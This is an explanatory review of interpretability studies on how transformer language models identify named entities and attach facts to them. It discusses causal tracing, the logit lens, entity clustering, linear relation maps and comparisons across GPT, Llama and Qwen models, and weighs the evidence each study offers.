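Morand and colleagues take the control as evidence that models develop specific mechanisms for entities. But a random sequence is usually neither common nor a unit of meaning, so the control can't separate the effect of being a name from the effect of being a common or meaningful phrase. Common phrases such as "in spite of" would have made a better comparison, and Morand and colleagues acknowledge that other meaningful units might behave like names.

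### Frequent names are easier than short ones

Morand and colleagues sorted names by both length and frequency in the Pile, and found that frequency was the main factor in how hard a name is to recover. Length mattered less, even though "France" is a single token, while the model has to recover all of "Mandelbrot" from the vector at its final token, "t".

This makes sense if the vector points to a name instead of spelling it out. For a name that appeared often in training, the vector only has to distinguish it from other common names, and the model's parameters can supply the tokens, however many there are. For a rare name, the vector would have to contain the spelling itself. It seems to have room for that, since Morand and colleagues optimised vectors from random noise until the model wrote a chosen name, and this worked for almost any name of reasonable length. But storing the spelling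 of a rare name is of little use if the model can copy the name from the text.

The idea of a pointer also helps explain an apparent conflict with the previous section. Feucht and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover a name's individual tokens only in the early layers, yet Phi-2 can generate those tokens from a vector taken from a much later layer. The model might discard the tokens and regenerate them from its memory of the name.

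The failures support the same conclusion. Given the vector for Roberto Mancini, Phi-2 wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football manager. For the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen, it wrote the name of Bjørn Dæhlie, a Norwegian cross-country skier. These vectors evidently contained the right nationality and profession but not enough to identify the individual. Other failures were closer to the correct spelling, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS".

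Some outputs that exact matching counts as wrong name the right entity. Phi-2 wrote "John Major" for "Major" and "Yangon" for "Rangoon", an older name for the same city. Exact matching therefore underestimates how often the vector identifies the entity. It can also overestimate this, because the model can write "Paris" correctly even if the vector doesn't distinguish the French capital from the city in Texas.

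### What averaging gains and loses

If the last token doesn't contain the whole name, combining the vectors of all its tokens might work better. Morand and colleagues tried the simplest way of doing this:

$$\bar{x}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\ell}$$

At the embedding layer, averaging the tokens' vectors raised Phi-2's success rate without context from 33 to 51 percent. The average contains something from every token but doesn't record their order, and in one case the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last token's vector from the middle layers did better, at 64 percent, so it must contain more than a mixture of the embeddings. Averaging the vectors from later layers improved the results further, as did a learned linear transformation that Morand and colleagues call cleaning.

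Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to fit a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector, then had the model write out the result. With ordinary last-token vectors, this produced exactly the right country for about 74 percent of landmarks in the test set. Averaging or cleaning the vectors improved the recovery of names but made these results worse.

A likely reason is that the average includes positions such as "Eif", where the model hasn't yet processed the rest of "Eiffel Tower". The vector there helps with spelling but may contain little about the tower's location. The cleaning step was trained only to recover names, and its training didn't reward preserving anything else. So the best vector for recovering a name isn't necessarily the best representation of the entity.

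### The Entity Lens

The task vectors can be used on any token, including tokens that aren't part of a name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. It resembles the logit lens but produces whole names instead of single tokens. The table shows part of its output for Phi-2 on the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark".

| Layer | Depth | At "Lights" | At "iconic" | At "landmark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
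| 6 | 19% | City of Lights | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 11 | 34% | Paris, the City of Light | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 21 | 66% | City of Lights | iconic | landmark |
| 26 | 81% | Paris | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | 100% | Paris | Eiffel Tower's iconic | Eiffel Tower |

The task vectors were trained only to reproduce the original mention, so "Paris", which doesn't occur in the phrase, is technically an error. But it shows that the model connects the nickname to the city. The output returns to "City of Lights" at layer 21, so the connection is more visible at some layers than at others. In the last layer, the vector at "landmark" yields the Eiffel Tower, which the phrase only implies.

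As with the descriptions of Diana, the vector goes through the model again before any output appears, and "City of Lights" could become "Paris" during this second pass. But the vector from layer 6 yields only the nickname after the same pass, so the vectors must differ in some relevant way. The task vectors don't explain the difference, because using the one from layer 20 throughout gave essentially the same results for these three words.

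The lens is less informative when the model also has the original sentence. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens outputs "Mandelbrot" at "latter", which Morand and colleagues cite as a correct association. But it gives the same output for the bare embeddings of "meet" and the comma, which contain nothing about Mandelbrot, so the model presumably got the name from the sentence.

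### Do mentions of the same entity end up together?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested more directly whether models identify entities. If a model does, its vectors for "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" should be close together, while its vectors for "Obama" should fall into separate groups depending on whether the name refers to Barack or Michelle.

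These are two different difficulties. A mention is ambiguous if it fits several entities, and Sakata and colleagues measured this as the entropy of the entities it refers to:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a mention's uses that refer to entity $i$. In the data, "Ohio" referred to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" referred to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. Its entropy is 1.20, so it is much more ambiguous than "Ohio".

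An entity has high variability if its mentions are spelled very differently from one another. Sakata and colleagues measured this as the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one mention into another, divided by the length of the longer mention. The Emmy Awards score low because their mentions all resemble "Emmy". New Zealand's Māori rugby team scores high because its mentions include both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

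To measure how well the vectors group by entity, they averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions to get a centroid and assigned every vector to the nearest one. The vectors nearest to entity $e$'s centroid form the cluster $C_e$, and all vectors for mentions of $e$ form the class $K_e$. Two fractions compare them:

$$\text{purity}_e = \frac{|C_e \cap K_{\hat{e}}|}{|C_e|} \qquad \text{inverse purity}_e = \frac{|C_e \cap K_e|}{|K_e|}$$

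Here $\hat{e}$ is the most common entity in the cluster. Suppose there are ten mentions of Michelle Obama, eight nearest to her centroid and two nearest to Barack's. Four mentions of Barack are also nearest to her centroid. Her cluster contains twelve vectors, eight of them correct, so its purity is 0.67. Its inverse purity is 0.8, because it contains eight of her ten mentions. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, which is 0.73 here.

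Sakata and colleagues applied this to about 165,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities. They plotted F1 against ambiguity or variability and used the area under the curve as an overall score. GPT-2 reached 0.80 for ambiguity and 0.66 for variability at its best layers. Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and two Llama-2 models reached 0.88 to 0.89 for ambiguity and 0.82 to 0.84 for variability. FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 0.35 for ambiguity and 0.61 for variability.

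Entities that go by very different names remained difficult. For example, Llama-2 7B reached an F1 of only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also been called Taugrés.

### Twenty dimensions

Before clustering, Sakata and colleagues reduced each vector to 20 dimensions, from 4,096 in Llama-2 7B, because the scores become meaningless in high dimensions. Even random vectors with 4,096 dimensions scored 0.99, since each vector helps determine its own entity's centroid and unrelated vectors are far apart. In 20 dimensions, random vectors scored 0.01, while Llama-2 7B's vectors still scored 0.91 over the full dataset.

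They conclude that the information needed to identify entities lies in a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. With thousands of entities in 20 dimensions, each entity can't have its own dimension, so entities must differ by their combination of values across those dimensions.

Sakata and colleagues chose the dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. This shows that someone who has the labels can find such a subspace, but not that the model uses it. The random vectors didn't go through the same procedure, so they don't show how much separation the procedure creates. The overall score of 0.91 is also less impressive given that FastText reached 0.85 in 20 dimensions. Most mentions in the dataset are easy to identify from their spelling, so the scores on ambiguous mentions are more informative.

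The table shows how the scores for ambiguity and variability change with depth in two models with 32 layers.

| Layer | Depth | Llama-2 7B, ambiguity | Llama-2 7B, variability | Llama-3 8B, ambiguity | Llama-3 8B, variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
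| 16 | 50% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 24 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The ambiguity score rises sharply in the first layer and then barely changes. This does not establish that one layer is enough to identify an entity. Sentences about Georgia the country tend to contain different words from sentences about Georgia the state, and one round of attention can bring some of those words into the vector. The groups could therefore separate by topic before the vector encodes which Georgia is meant. The variability score takes more layers to peak, especially in Llama-2 7B, perhaps because the model has to connect names that share few or no tokens.

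Variability scores then fall steadily, so the representations of different mentions of the same entity become less similar again. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with keeping them similar. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team, but different words follow them.

They also tested whether the model's answers varied by giving Llama-2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in" with different mentions of the same organisation. For organisations with similar mentions, the most common answer made up 71 percent of answers on average, compared with 39 percent for those with very different mentions. For example, the model dated the founding of the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 but the "Red Crescent" to 1919. The answers may vary more because the vectors are further apart, but the experiment didn't test this by altering the vectors,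 and it compared only 20 organisations of each kind.

In another test, they patched a mention's vector into a question about which of two similar entities it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. With vectors from layer 4 of 40, Llama-2 13B answered correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was somewhat more accurate for entities with better-separated vectors, but the correlation was only 0.18, so separation is a weak guide to whether the model can use the vectors to tell two entities apart.

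### Why the best layer depends on the test

Vicuna's descriptions were best about an eighth of the way through the model. Sakata and colleagues got their best overall clustering about a fifth of the way through, while Morand and colleagues recovered names best from the middle layers. The studies used different models, but that probably isn't the main reason their results differ.

Clustering requires only that mentions of the same entity be closer to each other than to mentions of other entities. A vector could meet that condition without containing enough information to spell the name. Recovering the name requires the model to produce every token in the right order, so "Yangon" is wrong if the mention was "Rangoon", even though both name the same city. Conversely, a vector that preserves the exact spelling may cluster badly, because mentions of the same entity can be spelled differently.

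The methods also process the vector differently. Clustering only reduces it to 20 dimensions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert it at the layer it came from, so a vector from layer 5 goes through only the layers above. Morand and colleagues insert it at the bottom and run it through the whole model again with a trained instruction. The model can use a middle-layer vector there, which suggests that representations at different depths have much in common.

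Another test worked best in even earlier layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on 25 models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear classifiers were most accurate in the first few layers, and their accuracy fell from there. Accuracy fell less for classifiers with an extra nonlinear layer, so later layers still contain some of the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. For an ordinary word, the embedding already provides most of what this test requires, so later layers have little to add. But at the end of a long name, the model first has to collect information from earlier tokens.

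A peak shows only the layer where one method can most easily read one kind of information. It doesn't establish where the model finishes identifying the entity, and Morand and colleagues found no clear point of completion in their similarity and knockout tests.

### Names that depend on context

A name's tokens don't always identify the entity, however well the model combines them. If a sentence begins with "Georgia", the words that show whether it means the country or the state can only come later, so the vector at "Georgia" can't contain information from them.

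Sakata and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model each sentence twice and using the vector from the second copy, where the whole first copy was available as context. Their scores therefore show how well a model can identify an entity when it has already read the full sentence. In ordinary text, the model often has less context at the mention, and later positions have to combine the name with the information that follows.

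When the words that clarify a mention come before it, attention can carry their information to the mention. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for attention heads that do this with ordinary ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated", which indicates meat. It also measured how well models of different sizes separated the meanings. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, scored 0.15 on a scale up to 1, while one with 6.9 billion scored 0.60.

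Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's different meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more similar, yet the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Patching showed that the remaining differences between the late vectors determined those predictions.

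Similarity can be a misleading measure of how much a model distinguishes between entities, because two vectors can share a large component unrelated to meaning and differ only in a few directions that the model's output depends on. This may also explain why ambiguity scores stayed high to the last layer in Sakata and colleagues' experiment. Their method selected the directions that separate entities, which a comparison of whole vectors would give much less weight.

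### When a mention is resolved too late

A model may resolve a mention correctly, but in too late a layer for the tokens that follow to make use of it. Attention in layer 15 can draw only on what other positions contain after layer 14. If the vector at a name first identifies the entity in layer 25, later tokens can use that information only from layer 26 onwards, and the computation at those tokens may already have determined an answer by then.

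*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that many errors arise this way. It calls this idea the race conditions hypothesis, after a type of software bug in which two processes run in parallel but give the right result only if one finishes first. In a language model, one process works out what a word means in context, and the other uses that word to answer a question.

Their prompts contained a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), an ambiguous word ("I see a bank") and a yes-or-no question ("Is it a geographical feature?"). Other prompts gave a country a different capital or indicated the gender of a person in a given profession. To make the task harder, they added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Each question had a counterpart with the opposite answer, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Gemma-2-9b-it,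 the main model, did very well without the extra sentences and much worse with them.

Lepori and colleagues first looked for the depth at which context stops affecting the answer. Blocking attention to the cue, five layers at a time, reduced accuracy, while blocking attention to the unrelated sentences improved it. Both interventions had an effect only in about the first half of the model. The logit lens showed a preference for the eventual answer from around layer 20, about where these effects ended. After this critical window, the model's additions to the ambiguous word's representation make little difference to the answer.

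They then used a version of the Patchscopes method to have the model describe the vector at the ambiguous word. The correct meaning appeared at later layers when the unrelated sentences were present. But in some of the questions the model got wrong, the correct meaning never appeared. A race doesn't explain those cases well, since the process that should have finished first apparently didn't finish.

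The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from moving vectors between layers. Lepori and colleagues copied the ambiguous word's vector from a later layer to an earlier one in the same prompt. This made the resolved meaning available before the critical window closed, and accuracy improved for all three kinds of prompt. The vector's additional processing might have caused the improvement, so they repeated the experiment while holding the vector constant across the layers in between. The results were similar, which suggests that the earlier timing caused the improvement.

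The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted the pair as correct if any combination worked. Adding random noise, with many attempts per pair, helped far less, so repeated attempts can't explain most of the gain. But someone building a working system wouldn't know in advance which vector to move or where to put it.

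None of these prompts tested an ambiguous personal name. The prompts with changed capitals come closest, but in those the country is unambiguous and the model has to override a fact about it. The same problem could plausibly affect "Michael Jordan" in a long text about the computer scientist, if later tokens drew on the name before the model had ruled out the basketball player.

Some evidence comes from mentions that describe an entity without naming it. In "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", the model must identify the company as Microsoft before it can find the CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 46 such questions whose parts Vicuna 13B could answer separately. It answered only about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly. When they replaced the vector at "of", the last word of "The current CEO of", with the vector from the end of the company's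 description, accuracy rose to 50 percent.

This fits the idea that the model often identifies Microsoft too late to look up its CEO in the remaining layers. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any combination of layers worked, and they had to know where the description began and ended. The patch also separated the two parts of the question, so some of the improvement may have come from simplifying the question.

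## How facts about the entity are added

A vector that identifies Angela Merkel doesn't necessarily contain the fact that her mother tongue is German. The model could add that fact at her name, together with many others, or only after combining the name with the question. Most of the early evidence that models add facts at the name, a process researchers call attribute enrichment, came from two studies of GPT models, from 2022 and 2023. A 2025 comparison of 17 models tested whether this also holds for newer models.

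### Damaging a name and restoring one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
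3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one vector, at one position and layer, with its saved version. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

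The total effect is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage a single vector repairs.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL could recall. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. As expected, much of the damage was repaired by restoring vectors in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to predict the answer. They also found a second group of influential vectors at the last mention token, whose influence peaked about a third of the way through the model. Restoring a single vector there recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points according to the main text, or 6.5 according to the appendix. When they picked the best layer for each prompt, the gain rose to 11 points, so the most influential layer varies from fact to fact.

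This peak alone doesn't show that the vector contains "Seattle". The noise makes the landmark unrecognisable, and the restored vector might only identify it, leaving later layers to look up its location.

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately to find out what the layers add. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, which suggests that the important information accumulates over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last mention token, restoring ten MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention outputs.

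The most informative test restored a vector as before, but held all MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early vector can therefore lead to "Seattle" only after the MLP blocks above have added to it, whereas a later vector already includes their contribution. Holding attention outputs fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between layers.

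Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognise the entity and add what the model has memorised about it. Attention, they concluded, later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also changed individual facts by editing one MLP block, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

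A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), repeated the blocking test on GPT-J and found that the MLP blocks that mattered were in layers 3 to 8 of 28. The paper proposes that attention in the earliest layers gathers the parts of the name at the name's last token, and these MLP blocks then add the facts.

Sometimes an earlier token in the name matters more than the last one. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the important MLP outputs were at "Windows", and the word "Electric" contributed little to recalling where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. In both cases, the first word of the name is enough to find the answer.

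### Counting related words

Causal tracing tests one fact at a time, but enrichment means that the model adds many facts at once. Geva and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with the attributes rate. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the last mention token and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. Separately, they collected Wikipedia passages that mention the entity (58 on average for the GPT-2 data) and listed the tokens in them, leaving out common words and short fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear in this list:

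$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_e|}{50}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the set of top tokens and $A_e$ is the list for entity $e$. If 20 of the 50 tokens appear in the Wikipedia passages, the rate is 40 percent.

In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. It was much lower in the middle and upper layers at the first token of the name and at the token after the name. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J, so most of the related words can't come directly from the embeddings.

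The table shows some of the top tokens for Mark Messier, a Canadian ice hockey player.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 52% | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence |
| GPT-2 | 35 | 73% | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Leafs |
| GPT-2 | 40 | 83% | NHL, Hockey, retired, Toronto, Leafs |
| GPT-J | 13 | 46% | Jr, Archives, ice, ring, Jersey |
| GPT-J | 17 | 61% | hockey, NHL, ice, Canadian, Toronto |
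| GPT-J | 22 | 79% | NHL, National, hockey, Foundation, Award |

Messier played for the Rangers and the Canucks but never for the Toronto Maple Leafs. The attributes rate would still count "Leafs" if the word appeared in any of the Wikipedia passages. Each list also contains more than a thousand tokens. The measure therefore shows the vector has moved towards the right subject area, which is weaker evidence than recalling a fact would be.

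Geva and colleagues tested where the related words come from by setting the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention blocks to zero at the last mention token. They measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent. The MLP blocks that matter are therefore well below the layers where the logit lens shows the words most clearly. This is consistent with the earlier result from causal tracing, although the two estimates come from different sources.

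Part of the 88 percent may have another cause. Early MLP blocks also help join the tokens of a name, so removing ten of these blocks could leave the model unable to identify Messier. The facts would then disappear because the model did not retrieve them, even if they were stored in other layers.

### "Beats Music is owned by"

Geva and colleagues describe three steps by which a model gets from an enriched name to an answer. Their example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which both models complete with "Apple".

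1. Enrichment. At "Music", the last mention token, early MLP blocks add information related to the company. One neuron that contributes strongly, in layer 20 of GPT-2, promotes words such as "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "software". In this prompt the question comes after the name, so the vector at "Music" can't depend on it. The model has to add facts here without any information about which one it will need.
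2. Arrival of the relation. The relation is the kind of fact that the prompt asks for, in this case the owner. Attention carries information about it from "is owned" to the final position, "by". This happens mostly in earlier layers than the transfer from the name, and it can overlap with enrichment.
3. Extraction. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" draw on the vector at "Music" and add "Apple" to the final position. What they extract depends on the information about ownership that is already there.

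Geva and colleagues found evidence for the order of these steps by preventing the final position from attending to either the name or the rest of the prompt. They tested about 1,200 facts per model, blocking attention in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, just under a fifth of the layers in each. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent at its peak. Blocking the name lowered it by up to 60 percent, and this peak came in later layers.

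These figures include an unrelated effect. GPT models rely heavily on the first position of the text, whatever token is there, and many of the prompts begin with the name. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position intact, blocking attention to the name caused a drop of at most 40 percent, but the two peaks came in the same order.

For the third step, extraction by attention, they applied the logit lens to what each attention block added at the final position. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the top token of at least one of these additions was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP blocks. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 percent for attention and 41 percent for MLP blocks. Extraction by attention is therefore typical, but this method did not detect it in about a third of the GPT-2 prompts.

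Attention also does more than copy the most prominent word from the name's vector. When Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that vector, the answers that attention extracted ranked only about 1,000th on average. Enrichment still helped, since extraction became up to 50 percent less frequent when they gave the attention blocks an early-layer version of the vector.

The attention heads themselves seem to store some of the facts. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link a token of the name to the answer. One head in GPT-2, for example, links "iPod" to "Apple". The model may therefore get an answer partly from the information it added at the name and partly from the head that extracts the answer.

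### Reading facts with a linear map

The logit lens shows only the facts that a vector already expresses as likely next tokens. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether facts are present earlier in some other form. For each relation, such as the instrument a person plays, they looked for one linear map that converts the vector at the end of any musician's name into the vector from which the model predicts the instrument:

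$$o \approx \beta\, W_r\, x^{\ell} + b_r$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last mention token after layer $\ell$, and $o$ is the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt. The matrix $W_r$ describes how small changes in $x^{\ell}$ change $o$. Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W_r$ from the model's derivatives and averaged both it and the offset $b_r$ over eight examples. The constant $\beta$, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects a tendency to underestimate the size of the changes in $o$. Unlike a probe, this map isn't trained on correct answers, so it can't learn the facts by itself.

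"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, using only examples that the model answered correctly. For each relation, it used an affine map from the entity's hidden state at an intermediate layer to the final hidden state that predicts the answer. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model in more than 60 percent of cases. Maps applied to the name's embedding did much worse, so the layers in between must add information that the maps use.

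The maps worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the name. This is good evidence for enrichment, because the musician's instrument was available at the name even without a question in the prompt.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse. They calculated how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to produce "guitar" instead of "trumpet", made that change, and let the model continue. When they used the best layer for each relation, these edits succeeded 81 percent of the time on average. The maps therefore capture directions that affect the model's answer rather than only correlating with it.

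For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J (25 to 61 percent of the way through the model), after which its accuracy fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase facts about the athlete to make room for information about the next word. In support of this, they found that accuracy did not fall this way when the answer came directly after the name, as in a list that pairs each athlete with a sport.

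The fall could also have a simpler cause. Once attention has copied the sport to the end of the prompt, later changes to the vector at the name hardly affect the answer. The derivatives become small, so the map fails even if the vector still contains the sport. When the answer directly follows the name, the vector at the name also produces the prediction, so its influence never disappears. The readable range may therefore end where the model stops using the vector, even if the facts are still in it.

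For other relations, the method worked poorly at every layer. GPT-J named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly, but no linear map matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the method did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. Alternatively, the model may not add these facts at the company's name. If attention heads store some of them, as Geva and colleagues propose, the complete answer would first appear at the end of the prompt.

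A fact can also be readable at the name when misleading text leads the model to give a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice and then asked for the fact, such as claiming that the capital of England was Oslo and then asking for the capital. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer 2 percent of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the entity, gave the true answer 54 percent of the time.

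### Predicting how much a model knows

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked whether the vector at a name shows how much the model knows about the entity, without testing any particular fact. They gave models the text "This document describes", followed by a name, and averaged the vectors at the last mention token from three layers around three quarters of the way up. A probe called KEEN then predicted what share of questions about the entity the model would answer correctly:

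$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the averaged vector after rescaling, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Pythia 12B correctly answered about two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington, so the ideal prediction for him is 0.67.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions about each, and tested the probe on entities outside its training set. Across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. Views of the entity's Wikipedia page gave correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe detects something more specific than how famous the entity is.

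After Llama 2 was trained further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the probe's scores for those entities rose, while scores for others tended to fall. This suggests that the probe responds to what the model has learned about an entity, but it could do so without detecting any individual fact. It might rely on a general signal of familiarity, or on the entity's type if models answer questions about some types more accurately than others. A correlation of 0.68 also leaves more than half of the variation between entities unexplained.

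These results are less informative about depth than the linear maps are. Gottesman and Geva chose layers where earlier studies had found facts easiest to extract, so their main results show that information about the model's knowledge is present three quarters of the way through the layers, but it may have been there much earlier. In GPT-J, the linear map for sports already worked after a quarter of the layers, and the blocking test placed the important MLP blocks at roughly that depth or earlier.

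### Do newer models work the same way?

All the main experiments on enrichment so far used models released before 2024, mostly from the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and several DeepSeek models built on Llama or Qwen. They used 100 facts that the models recalled correctly and ran three tests at the last mention token.

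In causal tracing experiments on GPT and Llama models, restoring the outputs of early MLP blocks generally did the most to recover the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer. Across the Qwen family, both MLP and attention blocks contributed.

They then applied Meng and colleagues' blocking test, using the layers where each kind of block had its most concentrated effect. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

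| Model | Layers | Attention blocked | MLP blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP blocks about as much as the other models do and hardly depends on attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the low figures for attention to a flaw in the test, because information can still reach the name by other routes when they block one layer.

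Their third test was a version of the knockout by Geva and colleagues. They set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP blocks to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the entity. They used a separate language model to compare each token with words from Wikipedia passages about the entity, and counted the token if it was similar enough in meaning to one of those words, so synonyms could count.

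In most GPT models and in Llama 3.1-8B, removing early MLP outputs caused the largest drops. In most Qwen models, removing early attention outputs caused a marked drop. Choe and colleagues plot these drops without stating their exact size, so the strength of the contrast is hard to judge. Some models were exceptions. Llama 3.2-3B depended on early attention, a DeepSeek model based on Qwen2.5-14B depended on both attention and MLP blocks, and another based on Qwen2.5-7B gave inconsistent results.

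Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention blocks. They checked whether the size of the MLP blocks, the number and type of attention heads, or the vocabulary could explain this, but none matched the pattern. Llama 3.2-1B, for example, has the same type of attention as Qwen and a vocabulary of similar size, yet its results resemble GPT-2's.

### Missing facts or unjoined names?

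The knockout result could occur even if attention stores no facts. The experiments on split words showed that early attention brings information about a name's first tokens to its last token. Without early attention, the MLP blocks could fail to supply facts about Pietro Mennea because they have not received his full name.

The results of the blocking test fit this explanation well. The test first restores a clean vector at the last mention token, which already includes what attention contributed in the layers below. If attention mainly assembles the name, blocking it after that point should do little harm, while blocking the MLPs should still prevent the model from adding facts. The table shows this pattern for both Qwen-based models. Under this interpretation, the test isn't flawed, and the two methods disagree because one intervenes before the model has assembled the name and the other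 intervenes after.

Differences in how quickly models join tokens could also explain part of the contrast with GPT-2. GPT-2 XL joins tokens over more layers than models with rotary position encoding do, so it may make up for five missing attention outputs later on. In Qwen, which uses rotary encoding, a window of five could remove most of the process. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B also uses rotary encoding and still depended more on its early MLP blocks.

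Choe and colleagues tested the role of joining a name's tokens by repeating causal tracing with single-token names. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in the GPT models, and they take this to show that the pattern isn't a by-product of longer names. The result counts against joining as the only cause, since a single-token name has nothing to join.

But attention can also pass information from a token to itself. In causal tracing, the noise damages the name's only embedding, and the restored attention output comes from a run in which that embedding was intact. That output may therefore contain enough of the original name for the MLP blocks to identify the entity and add the facts as usual. A knockout uses no noise and restores nothing, so it would avoid this problem, but Choe and colleagues ran only the tracing test on single-token names.

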